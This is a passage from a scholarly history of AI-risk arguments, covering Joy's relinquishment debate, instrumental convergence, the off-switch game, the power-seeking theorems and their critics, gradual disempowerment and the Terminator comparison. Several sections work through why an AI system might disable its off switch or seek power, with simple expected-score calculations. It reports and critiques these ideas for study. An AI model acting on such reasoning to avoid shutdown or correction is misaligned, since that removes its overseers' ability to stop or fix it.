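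Joy, a programmer, had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable, without much success, and he concluded that a future built on them would probably go worse than the optimists imagined. The same experience is also a reason to doubt that intelligent robots would arrive by the forecast date. Such robots would need software as well as computing power, and Joy wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine.

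Brown and Duguid attacked the "small step", complaining that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if everything after the first step were trivial. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from giving a machine the language or common sense of a five-year-old. They reported that experts at a 2000 conference on humanoid robots had collectively given a rating of zero out of five to the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings. This part of their reply has aged badly, because computers now learn from examples and converse fluently. Their complaint about missing steps does not depend on the technology of 2000, and it applies to forecasts of failure as well as doom.

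Joy does not mention *The Terminator*. His example from the screen is the Borg of *Star Trek*, a hive of partly robotic creatures. Other people brought the film into the debate. Brown and Duguid dismissed "Terminator-like fantasies of robot armies". In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the transhumanist philosopher Max More described the most pessimistic version of Moravec's forecast as a "Terminator-like scenario" where machines might remove people as an annoyance. Dixon (2000), a newspaper article about Joy's warning in *Manifest Technology*, was headlined with the question of whether the future would be *Star Trek* or *Terminator*. A debate about self-replicating technology and dependence on machines thus took on the imagery of a robot war, which Joy had not predicted.

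### Other critics and other catastrophes

Other critics of the time warned of different dangers. The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation based in Canada, called in its report *The Big Down* (2003) for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. It warned that untested particles might harm people's health and that corporations might gain control over the basic materials of industry. It also warned of "green goo", in which altered organisms, rather than tiny machines, escape control. Kalle Lasn, co-founder of the magazine *Adbusters*, objected to corporate power itself. He feared the harm that high technology would do when it worked as its owners wanted.

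Alexander Arnall surveyed nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and robotics in a 2003 report for Greenpeace. In the subtitle he called it "a technical, political and institutional map", so he was asking who funds and governs the research as well as what could go wrong. Bill McKibben discussed robots and nanotechnology in *Enough*, but he objected mainly to a life without limits, and that objection would apply even if both technologies were safe.

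Martin Rees was closer to Joy. In *Our Final Hour* (2003) he gave present civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving the century. He was particularly afraid of what a few people could do with biology, and he bet 1,000 dollars that an act of terror or a laboratory error would kill a million people in a single event by 2020. Joy shared this concern about small groups, but he also feared intelligent robots. Joy cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. These estimates are personal judgements about unprecedented events, and their rough agreement is weak evidence because the writers were reading one another.

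The legal scholar George Annas feared a war between humans and posthumans. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) drafted a treaty that would make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one carrying intentional, inheritable genetic changes. The draft says that creating a new human species or subspecies "could easily lead to genocide or slavery". Annas had explained how in a 2001 address to the World Conference against Racism, excerpted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Remembering George Annas (1945-2025)*. He thought humans and posthumans were extremely unlikely to accept each other as equals. Humans might see posthumans as a threat and kill them first, or posthumans might come to see humans as an inferior subspecies and enslave or slaughter them pre-emptively.

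Of all these dangers, this one most resembles *The Terminator*, since Skynet in the 1984 film also classes people as a threat and strikes first. But in Annas's version either side could attack, and ordinary humans may well start the killing. His posthumans are also genetically altered people with no machine parts. In *The Man on the Moon, Immortality and Other Millennial Myths*, Annas (2000) supported his argument by tracing the habit of labelling enemies as subhuman from the Crusades through the millennium that followed.

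In a 2005 essay on posthuman dignity, Bostrom replied that peaceful societies already contain people of very unequal strength and intelligence, and that adding enhanced people need not lead to genocide. This reply is good if enhancement spreads people along a continuous scale, but less convincing if enhanced people form a separate group, as Annas described. However, the victims in Annas's historical examples barely differed from their killers in natural ability. They were killed because of a group label, and people have based such labels on religion, language and skin colour without any genetic engineering. Annas's examples therefore support a general fear of group hatred better than a special fear of posthumans. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating superhumans, disrupting human nature*, still cites the treaty article as an example of the claim that enhancement endangers the species, and distinguishes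 this claim from complaints about inequality or designer babies.

### Relinquishment and the case against it

Joy reached his proposal by eliminating the alternatives. He argued that emigration into space would leave most people behind, and that the danger might follow those who left. He also rejected shields such as Drexler's proposed artificial immune system for the biosphere, made of defensive nanomachines, because it might attack the biosphere itself, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. This left relinquishment, which means limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge.

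Joy's main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally and without conditions. He said the United States saw that these weapons would be hard to create but easy for others to copy, so it was safer not to invent them. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. For the new technologies, Joy wanted inspections like those for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, with protection for trade secrets. He also wanted an ethical code that would require scientists to report violations. He admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy.

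The precedent only partly supports Joy. It shows that a country can judge restraint to be in its own interest, even if others do not follow. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, which Joy does not mention, and the treaty had no inspection system that could have exposed it. As Joy acknowledged, a ban on technologies with large civilian markets would be even harder to police.

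Max More called relinquishment unworkable and unethical. He complained that Joy had not done his reading, though More misreported the conversation in the hotel bar, naming Moravec as a participant instead of Searle. He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised wealth, health and military power, and that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technologies to the hateful and the ambitious.

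The disagreement over partial relinquishment depends on how much careful developers' work on defence reduces the risk. Let *a* be the chance that careful developers cause a catastrophe by accident, and let *r* be the chance that reckless ones cause it while the careful ones are also working on protection. If the careful developers stop, *a* falls to zero, but the chance that reckless ones cause a catastrophe rises from *r* to *s*. When these chances are small, stopping lowers the total risk only if *a* is greater than *s* − *r*. Max More assumed that protection works, which makes *s* much larger than *r*. Joy assumed that no shield could be ready in time, which makes *s* and *r* nearly equal, so even a modest *a* would justify stopping. Neither had measurements, and the answer may differ between technologies, because a vaccine laboratory adds a good deal to defence and one that builds free-living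 replicators adds little.

More objected on ethical grounds that relinquishment could deny treatment to billions of people with diseases that the new technologies might cure. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that people have learned to excuse. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a huge possible loss makes the cautious choice seem to have no downside. The comparison is a sound criticism of anyone who ignores the harm that caution can do. But More also wrote that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it improved the odds of survival, because he valued knowledge and progress above mere survival. Readers who do not share this ranking have no reason to accept his conclusion, and developing the technologies would put many such people at risk.

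Kurzweil was less hostile. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he wrote that he often defended Joy against critics who thought the dangers technically impossible, and that they disagreed only about the "granularity" of relinquishment. Kaczynski would give up all technology, while Joy, as Kurzweil understood him, would give up whole fields, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil thought this hopeless because nanotechnology results from countless separate projects making things smaller for different reasons. He argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, a debate in MIT Technology Review, he also called giving up technological advance "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations.

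Kurzweil supported "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. His examples come from nanotechnology, where Drexler's Foresight Institute had proposed that engineers should not build anything that could replicate in a natural environment. Merkle had designed replicators that must receive their instructions from a secure central computer, which can withhold them. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, technical defences and police surveillance. He took some comfort from computer viruses, which cause damage worth far less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers, and argued that people would respond much more vigorously to a replicator that could kill. They probably would, but defences against computer viruses improved through repeated attacks, and nobody can learn this way from an attack that destroys the biosphere.

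Kurzweil supported his case with another quotation from Kaczynski, who had written that modern technology is a unified system from which nobody can remove the bad parts and keep the good. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and risks are deeply entangled. But if Kaczynski were entirely right, the fine-grained bans would fail too, because they make sense only if people can separate some dangerous technologies from the rest. For example, people would have to be able to separate a replicator that works outdoors from one that works only in a factory.

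Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that people could choose what to ban. In excerpts that the Foresight Institute published in *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he pointed out that nobody can say even now whether cars have been good for society on balance, yet Joy wanted such judgements in advance. This is a reasonable objection to weighing up a whole technology, but a ban on free-living replicators requires only the much easier judgement that releasing them would be a disaster. The objection also applies to anyone who is confident that the benefits will outweigh the harm.

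### Brakes, and the order of arrival

Joy wrote that people were entering the new century "with no plan, no control, no brakes". Brown and Duguid replied that he missed the brakes because he looked only at technology. In 1940 a physicist had promised household power from uranium, and as late as 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but protesters, regulators, treaties and accidents kept the number to about 100. Genetically modified crops had also seemed unstoppable until consumers and farmers rejected them. One company earned less than a million dollars by licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs in the hundreds of millions when the maize contaminated other crops. Brown and Duguid expected Joy's warning to help prevent what he predicted, and called for new institutions like those that followed the atomic bomb.

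These examples show that technologies do not develop by themselves, but not that the same restraints would work on the people Joy feared most. A boycott can ruin a seed company and a regulator can close a power station because both are large, visible and dependent on customers, whereas a small group with a pathogen does not need customers. Brown and Duguid also described Joy's remedy as principled individuals refusing to do dangerous work, which leaves out the treaties and inspections he asked for.

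Brown and Duguid's reply also conflicts with the other main objection to Joy's proposal. More and Kurzweil argued that technology with large benefits is practically impossible to stop, while Brown and Duguid listed profitable technologies that protest and regulation had stopped or slowed. Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds under public pressure, which comes close to relinquishment on a small scale. If Brown and Duguid are right that protest and regulation can restrain technology, Joy was too pessimistic about the danger, but his remedy is more practical than More thought.

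Bostrom agreed that a ban on a feasible and profitable technology could not prevent every breach. An imperfect ban may be good enough for some products, such as ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal with destructive replicators. Rather than stopping all technologies or letting them all go ahead, he proposed differential technological development, which means influencing the speed and order in which they arrive. In biology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

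Bostrom applied the same reasoning to superintelligence and reached a conclusion Joy would probably have rejected. He wanted it to be developed early, despite its dangers, including the badly programmed goals he described elsewhere in the paper. He argued that people would have to face those dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could help them survive nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

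Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence and nanotechnology each carry a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, but that help from a superintelligence would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 5 per cent. If superintelligence comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. But this calculation assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, and Bostrom's argument for developing it first likewise gives no weight to the time people need to make it safe. If hurry raised its risk to 35 per cent, the chance of surviving both would fall to about 62 per cent, slightly worse than if nanotechnology came first.

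His definition of an existential disaster also gave him a reason to reject a permanent halt. It included any permanent failure to develop humanity's potential, so a civilisation that stopped for good would already have suffered one. This conclusion follows from the definition, and it will persuade only those who think that humanity's potential lies in becoming posthuman, which McKibben did not.

### What the replies leave standing

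Joy was not clear about what he wanted to stop. In some places he seems to mean all of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and in others only certain technologies within them. Kurzweil and More mostly attacked the broadest reading. Their case against a permanent, worldwide ban on whole fields is strong, because such a ban would need nearly everyone's agreement, give up large benefits and be extremely hard to police. Joy's example of the renunciation of biological weapons does not overcome these objections, because those who gave up the weapons kept the rest of biology.

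All three transhumanist critics nevertheless accepted some restriction. Max More saw a place for voluntary, fine-grained relinquishment where a safer technical path exists. Kurzweil thought relinquishment at the right level was part of a responsible answer. Bostrom went furthest, and in one scenario would accept more coercion than Joy proposed. If a laboratory built a general-purpose molecular assembler before anyone had a defence against dangerous replicators, he would have states limit its uses temporarily, monitor everyone, press the unwilling to join and, as a last resort, use force against a country that refused. He objected to bans that were permanent or could be evaded.

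A narrow ban also has better precedents than a broad one. In the 1970s, biologists paused certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety rules, then resumed them. Annas and his co-authors meant their draft treaty to last, but it is narrow too. It names particular acts, so inspectors would know what to look for.

The critics offered nothing so definite for thinking machines. Kurzweil's examples of fine-grained relinquishment all concern physical replicators. Max More recommended preventive measures against rogue AI and a close integration of people with computers, so that the machines would "become part of us", but he named nothing that researchers should not build. Such a limit is harder to set for AI. An engineer can remove a nanomachine's ability to live in the wild and still have a useful product, but the general intelligence that might make a machine dangerous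 is also what its buyers want. A ban on self-replication also would not prevent the drift that Kaczynski described, which requires only that machines make good decisions and people keep accepting them.

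## How loss of control came to be explained without hostile machines, 2001–2025

Joy and his critics argued about whether to stop building thinking machines, but they said little about what such a machine would be trying to do. Most of the people who took up this question in the following decade belonged to the transhumanist movement or worked close to it. Besides Bostrom, they included Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, spoke at the institute's Singularity Summit in 2007. People who hoped for superintelligence therefore wrote much of the early theory of how it could destroy humanity even without hostility.

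### A goal without limits

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom ranked the ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly end, roughly from most to least probable. He put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down, but ahead of an engineered virus. In his example, a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

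Bostrom describes the makers' error as turning a subgoal into a supergoal. People want the answer to a mathematical problem because it serves other goals, such as advancing science or building a safer bridge, and they would give up the answer if pursuing it meant losing those things. A machine whose only final goal is the answer has no such reason to stop. Even after finding a proof, it could use more hardware to check the proof again and raise its confidence from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. Wiener's bottle factory has the same fault, but Bostrom's machine does more damage because it is far more capable. In the example, he assumes this capability without arguing for it, and his only explanation for why engineers would give such a powerful machine such a bare goal is that they might make a mistake.

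### Machines without human motives

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length paper for the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky tried to show that people usually go wrong earlier, when they imagine the machine's character. He asked what would happen if someone punched an AI on the nose. A person would hit back, or would need self-control not to. Yudkowsky argued that this reflex depends on mental machinery that evolved because it helped our ancestors, and that an AI would not have it unless something put it there. Čapek's plot fits this view, because one of the makers has to add the robots' resentment. But kindness also depends on such machinery, so programmers cannot assume an AI will have it either.

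In 2008 Yudkowsky developed the point in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom co-edited. He asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds, with every human mind inside one tiny circle, and wrote that this "enormous space of possibilities" rules out reasoning about an AI as if it were a person. He also parodied a common inference by arguing that a superintelligence could build enormous cheesecakes, so the future will be full of them. Like Warwick's forecast of human farms, this argument omits any reason why the machine would want to do what it could do.

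The chapter also contains Yudkowsky's best-known remark, that an AI need neither hate nor love people, who are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The danger here comes from indifference rather than the malice of a machine revolt. But the map of minds shows only that an AI could have almost any motive, not which motives engineers are likely to produce. Engineers select systems that do what they ask, at least while they are watching, rather than choosing a mind at random. A system that learns from human writing may also pick up human habits, good and bad.

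### Drives and theses

In "The Basic AI Drives", presented at the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008, Omohundro argued that even machines with harmless goals could be dangerous. Unless its designers took special care, he wrote, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because these actions would help it win more games. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it. His list included self-improvement, self-protection, acquiring resources and preserving existing goals.

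Bostrom developed these ideas into two theses in a 2012 article and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means are useful "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples of such means were self-preservation, goal preservation, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

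If orthogonality holds, people cannot rely on a machine to become benevolent as it becomes more intelligent. If convergence also holds, a great many goals would bring the machine into conflict with people, who may try to switch it off and who use resources it could use. Bostrom applied this even to a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of π. He saw in this the beginnings of a case that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that this claim is hedged and that Bostrom never sets out the argument in full.

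### Why a system might avoid shutdown

Resistance to shutdown can follow from an ordinary task. Suppose a system scores 1 if it succeeds at the task and 0 if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.9 if it keeps running, but there is a 0.2 chance that someone switches it off first, in which case it fails. The system can disable the switch, which lowers its score by 0.01. Its expected score is 0.72 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.89 if it disables it.

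- If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
- If it disables the switch, its expected score is 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89.

In this calculation, survival matters only because the system cannot finish the task after shutdown, or, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The system does better by disabling the switch whenever the loss from doing so is smaller than the chance of shutdown multiplied by the chance of success, here 0.18. A very short task may not meet this condition. If the chance of shutdown before the system finishes is only 0.001, disabling the switch gains less than 0.001, which is smaller than the loss of 0.01.

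An obvious remedy is to give the system a score *b* for being shut down, instead of 0, so that leaving the switch alone is worth 0.72 + 0.2*b*. If *b* is below 0.85, the system still does better by disabling the switch. If *b* is above 0.9, it does better by switching itself off at once. Designers therefore have to set *b* between 0.85 and 0.9, a range that exists only because disabling the switch lowers the system's score. Without that penalty, even the ideal value of 0.9 would leave the system indifferent between leaving the switch alone, disabling it and switching itself off. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, met a similar difficulty in a 2015 paper on "corrigibility", the property of accepting correction.

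The calculation holds only if the system has some representation of the switch and what it does, can interfere, and has a score that depends only on the task. Skynet in the 1991 film meets all three conditions, but an ordinary chess program fails the first two, so it does not resist being switched off.

### The off-switch game

The compensation scheme treats shutdown as an accident, like a lightning strike, that the designers have to compensate for. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats it as information. The paper models a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

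Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the person presses the switch only when the action would do harm, so the robot can infer that if it is stopped, it was about to make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot in this position never does worse by waiting for a rational person, and does strictly better if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. In the example, the robot expects 6 from waiting and 2 from acting, so its incentive to wait is 4. The incentive shrinks as the robot grows more certain. A robot that is 95 per cent sure the action is good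 expects 9.5 from waiting and 9 from acting.

The result also depends on the person's judgement. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting only if *e* is below 0.4. For the robot that is 95 per cent sure, *e* has to be below 0.05. With these symmetrical payoffs, deferring is better only when the person is less likely to err than the robot acting on its own judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But a superintelligence might regard all of us as toddlers, and if it were also confident about what we want, it should, by this reasoning, ignore the switch.

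Designers could respond by making the robot less certain about what people want, but a robot that knows too little cannot choose useful actions. In the paper's simulations, this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions available. The model also covers only one decision, treats waiting as harmless, and lets the robot learn about the person's wishes only through the switch. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and calls the specific distributions in the original paper typically unrealistic.

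The game's most demanding assumption is that the designers have already built a machine that aims at the person's good. If training has given the machine a distorted idea of that good, it will treat the switch as evidence about the wrong thing. The game does show that intelligence alone does not make a machine avoid shutdown. A machine with the right kind of goal and the right amount of doubt can have a reason to keep its off switch.

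### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom had claimed that most goals, not just carelessly chosen ones, create an incentive to gain power. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of this claim. They begin with a story by Marvin Minsky, much like Bostrom's, in which a machine turns the planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Critics had dismissed such stories as anthropomorphism, and the paper examines whether the tendency to seek power could have a purely mathematical source.

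The paper models the world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite number of states, a set of actions, and fixed chances that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a score. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a shutdown state can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward can expect 2/3, and one with ten states to choose from can expect 10/11.

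The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose one action leads to permanent shutdown and another leads to a room with two states, A and B, where the agent can stay for ever. If a reward function makes shutdown the best place to end up, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and A makes the room the better choice. Each function that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours the room, while some functions favour the room both before and after the exchange. This makes the room the better choice under most ways of assigning the rewards. If the three rewards are different, it is better in four of the six possible orderings.

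Turner and colleagues use symmetries like this one to prove that optimal policies tend to keep options open. When an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, its optimal policy also tends to avoid shutdown. In their Pac-Man example, if we keep the game's rules but replace the score with another reward function, most replacements still make it better to avoid a ghost than to die, because a living player can reach more states.

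The paper's theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and seldom observe everything. "Most" means most permutations of the rewards, each counted equally, but designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The further claim that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, removes the requirement of optimality and extends the result to many ways of making decisions, as long as changing a parameter can redirect them towards different outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli only speculate about whether the training of real systems resembles this closely enough for the result to apply.

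### Do the theorems apply to real agents?

For the sake of argument, Gallow grants Bostrom that a superintelligence, "Sia", has desires, and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He finds that in a single decision between leaving people alone and disempowering them, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other.

The apparent conflict with the swapping proof arises because the models differ in what an agent can care about. In the simple example above, the agent cares only about where it ends up, whereas Gallow lets Sia also care about how she gets there. For example, if she loves calculating π, she may dislike stopping to conquer the world, even if that would bring her more computers. Gallow also separates two claims that Bostrom's wording combines, that something would help most agents achieve their goals and that most agents will pursue it. Being a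 billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one because trying would demand too much of them and might fail.

Gallow finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her present desires, and acts that allow more choices later. None of these biases amounts to a drive for survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so, other things being equal, random desires make her more likely to choose it. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false.

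In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler dispute part of what Gallow concedes, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin questions an earlier step. Bostrom's argument depends on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin argues that the leading accounts do not yield the dangerous conclusion.

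*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, examines how much even a successful theorem would show and distinguishes three claims. The first is that some things, such as money, would help agents to achieve many goals. The second is that agents are therefore likely to pursue those things, and the third is that they are likely to pursue them so far that humanity permanently loses its power. Only the third claim supports a forecast of catastrophe. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without wiping out every competitor.

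Thorstad tests the counting argument with an imagined place called Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. A sophisticated agent might notice that the dream states are much alike and treat them as one, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number. Alternatively, most agents might really go in, in which case people could neutralise a dangerous machine by offering it Dreamland.

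Dreamland is a good objection to counting reward functions, but it does not affect the calculation that gave 0.72 and 0.89, which concerns a system whose goal is to finish a task. Such a system would avoid Dreamland, as it avoids shutdown, because it could not finish the task there. Gallow's random desires do not affect the calculation either, since engineers train systems to complete tasks and do not choose their desires at random. The result could reverse if the system also valued something besides the task. If leaving the switch alone were itself worth more than 0.17 to the system, it would do so.

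Thorstad's complaint about "designer neutrality" is strongest here. He objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the system, although those people will try to give it values of this kind. In an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, a superintelligence strips resources from any region of the universe that it does not care about. Thorstad answers that designers could make it care a great deal about the region where people live. This is easy in the model, where caring is a number the designers set. Nobody can set such a number directly in a system that learns its values through training, so much of the disagreement is about how reliably training can instil them. Thorstad says that people who predict failure must argue for it. This is a fair criticism of the theorems, but an engineer who wants to deploy a very powerful system also needs evidence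 that the training worked.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) extends his criticism beyond the theorems and finds that none of the leading defences of convergence is strong enough to support the argument that AI will disempower humanity. He and Gallow have made it hard to argue from theory alone that catastrophe is the default outcome. Neither claims to have shown that a capable system would accept shutdown, and Gallow calls for careful empirical work on what future systems will want.

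### Gradual disempowerment

All of these arguments concern an agent with a goal that could outwit the people around it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without such an agent. It starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. If AI can do these jobs better or more cheaply, organisations have a reason to replace people, who then lose the bargaining power that came with being needed.

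If a government raises 60 per cent of its revenue by taxing wages, a general strike threatens most of its income, so ministers have to listen. If AI companies later pay nearly all the tax and wages supply only 5 per cent, the same strike hardly matters. People may still have the vote, but the government has less to lose by ignoring or manipulating them, and AI systems may write much of what they read. Losses in one area also make losses in the others more likely. For example, people without wages have less money to influence politics, and with less political influence they find it harder to protect their incomes.

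In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people could lose control even if no machine seeks power and every machine does exactly what its owner asks. Nor does the account require a single transformative advance. The danger it describes is that institutions stop depending on people, whereas in the Kaczynski passage that alarmed Joy, people come to depend on machines. Bostrom had allowed for slow disasters in 2002, which he called "whimpers", but those begin only after a posthuman civilisation has arisen, while gradual disempowerment could begin with present-day companies and governments.

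*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many systems rather than one. It traces a path from capable AI to widespread use, then to the loss of human jobs, and finally to people being unable to afford what they need to survive. This path resembles Moravec's forecast of robot industries that price people out of existence. According to the paper, much of the protection is likely to come downstream, from how societies introduce AI and provide for people's needs, because there is no single faulty machine to fix.

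The gradual account is weakest in assuming that people will let the process run to the end. Voters could tax AI companies and guarantee incomes while they still have power, and they might notice mass unemployment sooner than they would notice a scheming computer. Competition makes such measures harder to adopt, since a country that protects human jobs may fall behind one that does not. Humanity as a whole also may not lose control. If the systems obey their owners, the result may be rule by Kaczynski's small elite, a different disaster that would need different remedies. For everyone to lose control, the owners must also hand over decisions that they can no longer understand or take back without serious loss.

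*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises two of the gradual scenarios and identifies an assumption that such accounts share, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption needs a defence because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and long supply chains, which a society falling apart under mass unemployment might not keep running. The objection applies mainly to versions with a visible social collapse, since AI could keep advancing if life remained comfortable while people's influence declined.

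What someone should do about loss of control depends largely on which explanation of it they accept. Blowing up a laboratory works in *Terminator 2* because one company has the only processor, but it would do nothing about a trend across thousands of companies.

| Account | Cause | Onset | Form of harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Terminator* (1984) | A military network classes all people as a threat | Sudden | Nuclear war, then a campaign to exterminate the survivors | Armed resistance |
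| *Terminator 2* (1991) | The network reacts when its operators try to turn it off | Sudden, within weeks of entering service | Nuclear war | Destroy the research before anyone builds the network |
| Joy's essay (2000) | Technologies that copy themselves, and robots that outcompete people | Days for replicators, much longer for robots | A ruined biosphere, or people who cannot afford to live | Relinquishment, with inspections and an ethical code |
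| Misspecified goal | Designers leave out of the goal something that people need | Possibly sudden, once the system is powerful enough | The system uses up or destroys what people depend on | Better goals, and systems that remain unsure of them |
| Shutdown avoidance and power-seeking | Shutdown or a lack of resources would stop the system from reaching its goal | When the system becomes able to interfere | People can no longer correct or stop the system | Goals that give the system a reason to defer to people |
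| Gradual disempowerment | Organisations replace people because AI works better or costs less | Slow, with no clear starting point | People lose influence over the economy, the state and culture | Regulation, international coordination and stronger human influence over institutions |

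## Resemblance to The Terminator as an objection to AI risk, 2007–2026

While theorists were explaining how a machine could be dangerous without malice, other people cited the *Terminator* films as a sign that the danger was imaginary. Warwick's publisher had used the film in 1997 to make his warning vivid, and Wikipedia's editors later did much the same. Brown and Duguid had used it in 2001 to dismiss such warnings, but only in passing. From 2007, people on both sides argued about the comparison itself, and about whether we can learn anything about a risk from its resemblance to a film.

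### Fictional evidence

In an October 2007 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that more than half the time when he introduced the subject of advanced AI, people asked whether he meant something like *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He called this generalising from fictional evidence. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*, quotes a summary that describes the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented for a story.

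A witness describes a car crash partly because the crash happened, so the description carries information about it. A scriptwriter in 1984 has no such connection with 2029, so the script can contain no more information about that year than the scriptwriter already had. Viewers know this, and as Yudkowsky pointed out, people who had seen the films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997. But he thought they still treated the story as a historical case, as if the war had happened on another planet and might now happen here.

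Vivid details add to the problem. A forecaster can give probabilities to several outcomes, but a film-maker has to choose one and fill in the details. The story of Skynet in the second film requires that a contractor builds the system, it becomes self-aware within 25 days, its operators try to switch it off, it responds with a nuclear war, and some people survive to fight. If each of these has an even chance, given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of about 3 per cent. The claim that people could lose control of a machine must be at least as likely, because the story is only one of the ways it could come true. But the story may seem more likely because it is easier to picture.

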